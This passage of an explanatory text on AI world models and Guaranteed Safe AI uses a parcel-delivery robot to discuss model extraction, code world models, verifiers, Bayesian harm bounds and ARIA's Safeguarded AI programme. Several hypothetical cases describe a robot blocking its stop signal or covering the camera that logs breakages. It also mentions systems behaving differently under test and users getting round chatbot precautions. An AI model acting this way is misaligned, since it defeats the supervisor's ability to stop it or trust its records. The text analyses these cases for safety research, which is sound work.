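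Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes. Training data that can't settle the direction of an arrow therefore can't by themselves produce an agent that adapts. A robot trained only on the table of floors and signs has no basis for choosing well once the signs disappear, whatever learning method it uses. This is a stronger kind of result than Halpern and Piermont's, because performing well in the real environment requires a roughly correct model, while having consistent preferences does not.

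The theorem sets a demanding condition for the agent, which must cope with changes to every variable, including hidden ones. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect utility through any other variable, so the agent has no incentive to control one. As proved, the theorem therefore doesn't cover a robot that can block its stop signal. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such agents, because the assumption about the decision mainly simplifies the proofs.

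### A world model inside a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do change the world. The goals vary, but the environment stays the same. It is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent can see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the lift, press the button next, then eventually reach the office", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

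Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's behaviour. The theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often crossing a wet corridor breaks a parcel. She gives the robot the goal "Either turn left, then cross the wet corridor ten times with at most k breakages, or turn right, then cross it ten times with more than k." The first turn only shows which side of the bet the robot has taken. A perfect agent turns right when k is low and switches to left once k reaches the median number of breakages. If half of all crossings break the parcel, the median is 5, and the observer estimates the breakage rate as (5 − ½)/10 = 0.45. With a hundred crossings, her estimate is 0.495.

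Each crossing adds two steps to the goal and the first turn adds one. For a true probability of one half, the theorem gives these limits on the error:

| Crossings | Depth of goal | No failures | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

An agent must have an accurate model if it succeeds even a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals two thousand steps deep.

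The guarantee does not hold for short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is. The guarantee is also too loose to cover rare events. If a crossing damages the robot once in a thousand times, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself, so a capable agent need not know that the accident can happen. This is a serious problem for anyone using the extracted model to check safety.

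The theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half, because a robot that knows nothing about breakages can toss a coin to pick its side of the bet and then play that side perfectly. It wins half the time, which is at least half of what any agent could achieve. Cifuentes also proves that the agent needs to be competent only at goals that combine two sequences, and there are far fewer of these. If hidden variables make every state look the same to the agent, we can't learn from its behaviour how the states differ.

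Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps and questioned them with goals of increasing depth. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows:

| Training steps | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
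|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For scale, five possible outcomes have an average probability of 0.2. Deeper questions hardly helped with the agents that had trained least, presumably because there was little more to extract from them. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But all the agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the extraction procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim that agents trained without an explicit model learn one anyway.

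### What an extracted model can explain

If these results carry over to practical systems, a supervisor could question an opaque agent, write down the model its behaviour implies, and analyse that model for causes, incentives and intentions, as Richens and Everitt suggest. The method that uses bets needs an agent that will pursue any goal it is given, so it doesn't suit the parcel robot, which has only one goal. The method that changes the environment works with a single goal.

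For explanation, the supervisor wants to know what the robot believes, which may be false. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover an agent's own model if the agent is nearly optimal *according to that model*, instead of in the real world. Suppose a version of the robot that accepts any goal believes that wet floors break 10% of parcels. In the bet with a hundred crossings, it changes sides at k = 10, which gives an estimate of 0.095. A supervisor who knows that the true figure is 50% can correct the robot's belief before any parcels break.

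However, the theorem proves only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. The agent might not use such a model to choose its actions. An explanation built from the reconstruction could then describe the world accurately but misdescribe how the agent decided, and explainability requires both to be right.

The reconstruction may also be unreadable. It is a table of probabilities over states that somebody has to list beforehand, and with only 20 states and 5 actions it has 2,000 entries. The procedure doesn't group the states into concepts such as floors, signs and parcels. If the states are camera images, the supervisor would need something like Sreedharan and colleagues' method to fit her own concepts to them afterwards.

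Some causal questions cannot be answered from the table. Richens and colleagues point out that when two variables change within the same time step, an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which one causes the other. A robot could achieve every goal it was given in this building and still be unable to explain correctly why the sign is up. It would need that explanation only if somebody changed how the building works.

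### Models written as programs

A language model can write a causal model in readable form from the start, as an ordinary program or a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists each action's preconditions and effects much as STRIPS did. *Agent2World* (2025) defines the task as turning a text description into an executable model that contains the facts that can hold, the available actions, and the state each action leads to. The planner then runs this model to predict the results of its plans. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) stresses that the language model writes the rules but doesn't make the predictions. People can therefore inspect the rules, rerun them and get the same result. However, each environment needs its own program.

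The system tests a program by replaying recorded experience. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes GIF-MCTS, a 2024 method in which a language model edits a simulator and a search procedure keeps the versions that best fit the recorded transitions. If the record shows that the parcel broke when the robot slipped in the corridor, a version that predicts an intact parcel scores lower, and the language model tries another edit. According to the survey, such methods often take a lot of computation because the system repeatedly writes, refines and runs programs.

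WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, searches for one large Python program that models the whole environment. According to *PoE-World* (2025), this approach needs little data but rarely works beyond simple grid worlds, because the search becomes too hard. PoE-World instead combines many small programs. Each gives probabilities for what happens next, and the system multiplies these and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one program gives a parcel an 80% chance of breaking and another gives it 20%, the combined chance is 50%. From a brief demonstration, PoE-World built a model of Montezuma's Revenge good enough to plan with. However, combining programs makes explanations harder, because the 50% that the planner uses appears in neither program.

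*One Life to Learn* (2025) describes an agent that explores without guidance and learns programs that model environments with random events. Exploring helps the agent get the sign of a causal effect right, because its actions are experiments, though only on the variables it can affect.

Learned causal models vary widely in accuracy. *Mind-Studio* (2026), which aims to capture an environment's mechanisms and not just its surface changes, reports 48.7% on a score it calls NSP, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, and reaches five of eight subgoals. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) accepts a program only after checking it. The accepted programs reproduced their environments exactly, and planning with them worked as well as planning with the true rules. Planning with a model that predicted nonexistent transitions worked worse than having no model. The seven-billion-parameter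 language model that wrote the programs, small by current standards, failed once more than about eight rules interacted. A larger one might handle more, but an office with lifts, doors, phones and a cleaner has far more than eight rules.

### Errors that pass the tests

A program can pass every test and still have the causes wrong. Suppose the parcel robot's log covers 25 trips through the corridor, five of them on a wet floor. There is a 21% chance (0.9⁵ × 0.95²⁰) that the sign was up on exactly those five days. The rules "a wet floor breaks half the parcels" and "a sign breaks half the parcels" then fit the log equally well. A robot with an arm that planned using the second rule would take down the sign and walk into the corridor. A language model would probably choose the first rule, because its training data covers wet-floor signs. Such background knowledge can substitute for an experiment,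 but it is least reliable in unusual places, where the supervisor most needs the log to correct it.

Tests can also miss rare errors. It takes about 300 faultless test transitions to be 95% confident that a program is wrong less than 1% of the time, and an error rate of 1% per step can distort the value of a hundred-step plan by more than a third of the maximum. Even that confidence holds only if the planner meets the same mix of situations as the tests did, and a planner that maximises over the program won't. Suppose the program has 1,000 combinations of state and action and is wrong about one, where it predicts that the robot will pass through a locked door. Testing 500 different combinations, chosen at random, will miss this error half the time. If the door offers a shortcut, the planner will route every trip through it, so every plan will be wrong even though the program is wrong in only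 0.1% of cases.

That error doesn't last, because the robot walks into the door, the new record contradicts the program, and the language model repairs the program. The opposite error can last indefinitely. If the program wrongly treats an open door as locked, the planner never sends the robot there, so the robot never collects the record that would correct the program. Repairing the program through use therefore tends to remove errors that make plans look too good, but not errors that make them look too bad. The repair also comes too late if the first failure does lasting damage.

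The same process can undo a safe design. Suppose the log contains no presses of the stop button, so the program has no rule for it. The robot then leaves the signal alone for the same reason Holtman's planner does. The first time the supervisor stops the robot, the program's prediction is wrong. The language model adds the missing rule, and once the robot expects her to stop 30% of its runs, it blocks the signal. The repair makes the program more accurate but the robot harder to control. To prevent this, the designer has to make the robot plan with a separate model, as Holtman does, and remove the button's effect from that model after every repair.

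## Guaranteed Safe AI: checking plans against a world model

A planner that searches a flawed model tends to find the flaws, like the locked door that its program treats as open. A designer can put a check between the plan and the robot, so that the planner may propose anything but a separate program has to approve the plan before it runs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs of this kind. Each has three parts:

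- The *world model* predicts what a plan would do.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* tries to prove that the plan meets the specification according to the world model, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

If verification fails, the plan doesn't run. The verifier examines only the planner's output, so the check is the same whether the plan comes from the parcel robot's expected-utility calculation or from a neural network that nobody understands.

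Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently in one.

### Grades of strength

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it.

| Grade | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
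|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no guarantee |
| 1 | black-box simulator trained on data | a pool of human judges | ad hoc tests |
| 2 | learned distribution over causal models, tested against models people have written | natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for limited properties | randomised tests built from templates |
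| 4 | models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | rules that an AI assembles from parts people have audited | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | handwritten rules for broad properties | inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
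| 7 | | everything people want, in every context | grades 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier of grade 8 or above. They put handwritten world models at grade 4 or 5, which seems generous. The parcel robot's model is handwritten, but its 20% figure for wet floors comes from experience with one corridor rather than physics, so grade 3 fits it better. Programs written by language models could reach grade 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

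The first grade is common in current systems and provides the least that can be checked. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that predictive models often capture correlations instead of causes, and usually leave out the conditions under which their predictions hold. An engineer needs to know those conditions before relying on the predictions.

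Unlike a goal function, a safety specification can be satisfied completely. Dalrymple and colleagues require this so that the planner gains nothing by optimizing further. A specification can also express conditions that a per-step reward usually can't, such as a limit on a probability or a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

### A certificate for one delivery

Suppose the specification for the parcel robot is "The probability of breakage is at most 0.02." A parcel taken through the corridor breaks with probability p/2, where p is the probability that the floor is wet. If p is 0.2, the probability of breakage is 0.1, so the verifier rejects the corridor and accepts the detour. When p is between 0.04 and 0.133, the corridor has the higher expected utility but violates the specification, so the robot has to take the detour.

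A better plan is to look for the wet-floor sign first, and take the corridor only if there is no sign. The certificate for this plan could read:

1. The floor is wet on 20% of days, and the cleaner forgets the sign on 10% of those days, so the floor is wet without a sign on 2% of days.
2. A wet floor breaks half of the parcels that cross it, so the corridor breaks at most 1% of all parcels.
3. The detour breaks none.
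4. The probability of breakage is therefore at most 0.01, which meets the limit of 0.02.

This proof is short enough for a grade 10 student to follow, but its premises describe the model. If the cleaner forgets the sign on half of all wet days, the plan breaks 5% of parcels. The proof is still valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, but one premise is false.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that always meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For the parcel robot, an error rate of 0.1% per leg adds about 0.003 to the risk on a three-leg run, so the total of 0.013 is still acceptable. An error rate of 1% adds about 0.03, which exceeds the limit by itself. The accuracy of the calculation depends on the value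 of ε, which the verifier can't prove.

The specification can also protect the supervisor's control. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme based on these ideas, gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For the parcel robot, the rule could be that no plan may make the stop signal less likely to reach the robot than if it stood still. The fixed-goal robot still has an incentive to block the signal, because it values blocking it at 6 and leaving it alone at 4.9, but the verifier rejects the plan to block it. The verifier also rejects the basement route if the world model records that the signal doesn't reach the basement. If the model omits some other dead spot, the robot may choose a route through it for other reasons, and the verifier won't reject it.

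A certificate shows why a plan is acceptable, but not why the planner preferred it to other acceptable plans. If the planner is a neural network, the supervisor gets a proof about the sign and the floor but learns nothing about why the network chose the plan.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

There may be no good basis for saying that the cleaner, a person, forgets the sign 10% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour by *nondeterminism*, which means listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

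Suppose the supervisor knows only that the cleaner forgets the sign on between 5% and 30% of wet days. The other probabilities stay as they were, so the plan breaks between 0.5% and 3% of parcels. The verifier rejects the plan because the risk could be as high as 3%. If the supervisor can reduce the upper limit on forgetting to 20%, perhaps with a checklist, the risk is at most 2% and the plan passes.

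Like robust Markov decision processes, this approach combines ordinary probabilities with a worst case. A robust planner chooses its plan based on the worst case for its payoff, which is why the fixed-goal robot blocked the stop signal to guard against frequent stops. The verifier considers the worst case for the specification, and uses it only to reject plans. The robot can still use its best estimates to choose among the plans that pass.

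Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had earlier proposed this mixture in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The architecture separates three jobs that a single trained system would do together: learning a world model and people's wishes, planning with them, and acting in real time. Its models use *credal sets* (convex sets of probability distributions). Some AI services help people write the model and look for predictions that would surprise them. Others help people state their wishes and look for outcomes that people would hate even though they meet the stated wishes. A verified simulator searches for ways a policy could go wrong. A bargaining procedure chooses between policies on behalf of people who disagree, and those people review the result before deployment.

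The plan was meant for AI powerful enough to transform the world, and it depends on four assumptions:

1. People can understand a world model that is accurate enough for the purpose.
2. They can name a set of features of the future that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely if kept near zero.
3. AI can speed up the verification without being able to affect its correctness.
4. Time limits can stop a capable system from making its influence permanent.

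Dalrymple expected that if any of these assumptions failed, people would notice before deployment. This is plausible for the third, since a verifier that can't find a proof doesn't approve anything. It is less plausible for the first, because people may not discover that a model left something out until they act on it.

According to a summary in the comments on the proposal, most of the difficulty lies in making the set of models wide enough that any harmful scheme fails in at least one of them, but narrow enough that some useful plan succeeds in all of them. If the parcel robot's model allowed passers-by to do anything at all, one of them might knock the parcel to the floor on the detour, and no delivery plan would pass. Dalrymple now regards the draft as largely outdated, and its successor is the Safeguarded AI programme.

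### Bounding harm with the theories that remain

A set of models can also come from data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of theories, each of which predicts observations and gives every action a probability of harm. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted them well. To be safe, the verifier should use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible instead of averaging over all the theories.

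They offer two ways to pick the theory. The first is to choose the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the chosen theory's harm estimate is never too low once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much is enough.

The second method also works when the data depend on what the agent has done. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory *n* if

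$$P(n\mid D)\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}P(m\mid D).$$

Here D is the data, and the sum covers the theory and every theory ranked above it. The limit on harm is the highest estimate among the theories that remain. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit is never below the true theory's estimate of harm.

Suppose the parcel robot has three theories, under which a corridor trip breaks the parcel 1%, 5% or 20% of the time. Each has a prior probability of one third. With δ = 0.1, α must be less than 0.033, so we use 0.03. The table shows what happens if every trip so far has been safe.

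| Safe trips | Probability of the three theories | Average risk | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 8.7% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 56%, 37%, 7% | 3.8% | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 69%, 30%, 1% | 2.4% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 89%, 11%, 0% | 1.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 98%, 2%, 0% | 1.1% | 1% | 1% |

With a 2% limit on breakage, a verifier that averages would allow the corridor after 28 safe trips, the first method after 40 and the second after 85. If the true risk is 5%, no method should allow the corridor, but 28 safe trips in a row would still happen 24% of the time, while 85 would happen only 1.3% of the time. A breakage on the next trip would make the 5% theory plausible again, and the second method would close the corridor again.

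But the robot can't make those 85 trips itself, because the verifier forbids every one. If the detour closed, the robot would have no permitted route. Someone else has to supply the data, for instance by carrying parcels through the corridor. Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

The problem gets worse with more theories. With a million equally likely ones, α would have to be below one in ten million. At that setting, the 5% theory would survive 390 safe trips instead of 84. A large collection is also more likely to contain a theory that fits all the data but wrongly predicts that some harmless action is dangerous.

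The limit can also be too low. If the corridor breaks half the parcels, all three theories are wrong. The 20% theory soon becomes the most probable of them, and the verifier reports a risk of 20%. This is the misspecification problem again, and the theorem doesn't cover it because it assumes that the true theory has a prior probability above zero.

A subtler failure can occur if the robot tampers with the record of harm. Suppose the robot's camera logs whether each parcel broke. The theories "this parcel will break" and "the log will show a breakage" make the same predictions as long as the camera works, so the data can't show which is right. If the robot covers the camera and then drops a parcel, the log is evidence for the second theory, which is wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that both theories very probably remain in the set until the first time this happens, if α is small enough.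 The verifier can therefore reject the first attempt if tampering with the log is harm under the true theory, but the guarantee no longer helps after an attempt succeeds.

They tested the methods in a simulation with ten options, whose average rewards depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 possible lists. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 runs, the second method rejected almost every action with α near 0. With α near 1, it rejected few, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the theories, and sometimes got less reward and caused more explosions. This is weak support for using the method, because the settings that made it useful also removed most of its guarantee.

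The experiment also showed that a limit on each action can permit a high total risk. Even a verifier given the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per step, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The parcel robot's limit of 0.02 per delivery would allow a 64% chance of at least one breakage in fifty deliveries.

In larger problems, the probabilities are also hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks, which make errors. They ask how to stop the planner from learning to exploit those errors.

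### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate model of people and institutions. A model of the office might predict that the robot's shortcut will interrupt a meeting, but not that the managers will ban robots from the building after the third interruption. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty and can describe people by sets of possible behaviours. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

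The first reply works when a wide set of behaviours still leaves useful plans, as with the forgetful cleaner. The second shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI, but not that people could read or audit it. The third is true, but some methods assume much less. A stop button needs a working signal, while a certificate needs a correct account of everything relevant to the specification. Ammann partly concedes this in the thesis, suggesting that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness in fields with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology and macroeconomics.

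Specifications can also miss harms. A rule against breakage doesn't stop a robot from delivering every parcel intact to the wrong desk. The danger grows with the planner's ability, because a capable planner is better at finding plans that satisfy the rule in ways its author didn't intend. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that "harm" has no agreed boundary and that a chatbot's advice can do harm through long chains of events. They suggest conservative rules, such as removing any incentive to influence the outside world, but these also rule out many harmless plans. AI systems could also propose rules and look for cases where two candidate rules disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that most other approaches to AI safety face the same difficulty, because they also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Regulators and the public can also read and dispute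 an explicit specification.

A third objection is that proofs concern mathematical objects, while robots and computers are physical. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building up from simple sensors and processors that reveal tampering or erase their secret keys when it happens. They also want a *runtime monitor*, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

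For the parcel robot, the certificate assumes that the floor is wet without a sign on 2% of days. If the monitor found an unmarked wet floor on five days out of fifty, which would happen only 0.3% of the time under the model, it could switch the robot to the detour permanently. The backup matters when stopping is dangerous, as it was in the doorway of the goods lift. Certificates that cover a shorter period, such as a day, also help because the verifier has less to predict and errors have less time to accumulate. But the monitor, like the repairs to a learned program, comes too late if the first failure does lasting damage.

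### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began funding work in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that checks other systems' outputs, show that it worked in a safety-critical field, and persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine research teams joined the programme's work on applications.

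The plan has since changed. In late 2025 the agency cancelled an £18 million competition to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper would need. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the required abilities would probably arrive without special funding. The agency moved the money to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where results come faster.

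Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by producing software and hardware with machine-checked proofs. This aim is narrower, but it suits the method because engineers can describe a program's behaviour much more completely than an office's. They still have to make assumptions about attackers and hardware.

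The public page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Another team, working on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses, and is working with companies to test them. The page reports no measured results from a working gatekeeper. The best precedent that Ammann cites is an older American programme, HACMS, whose formally verified software ran on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by testers.

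Smaller systems outside the programme already check the plans of AI agents built on language models. Some are weak in the paper's terms, such as the gates described in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, where a language model simulates the outcome of each action and lets it proceed only if the simulation succeeds. This amounts to a grade 1 world model. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) instead verifies a safety policy in advance and then checks each proposed action against it, so the slow verification is finished before the agent starts.

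*Soteria* (2026) comes closer to the original proposal. A language model writes a plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them, and a verifier checks the whole plan against formal rules before the agent uses any tool. A monitor then blocks violations while the plan runs. In the reported tests, the agents never violated a specification, whichever language model they used. Their task completion rates were also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best competing method.

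These results depend on rules and descriptions that people supplied. A language model drafts the formal rules, and people validate them by hand. The verifier also assumes that each tool matches its *contract*, a formal description of the tool's effects. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds weaknesses at every stage of such systems. The specification may not mean what its author intended, the verifier may use an inaccurate model, and a monitor may block individual unsafe actions without making the whole task safe. If the parcel robot's contract for "cross the corridor" stated that the parcel stays intact, a system like *Soteria* would approve the crossing even if the corridor were flooded.
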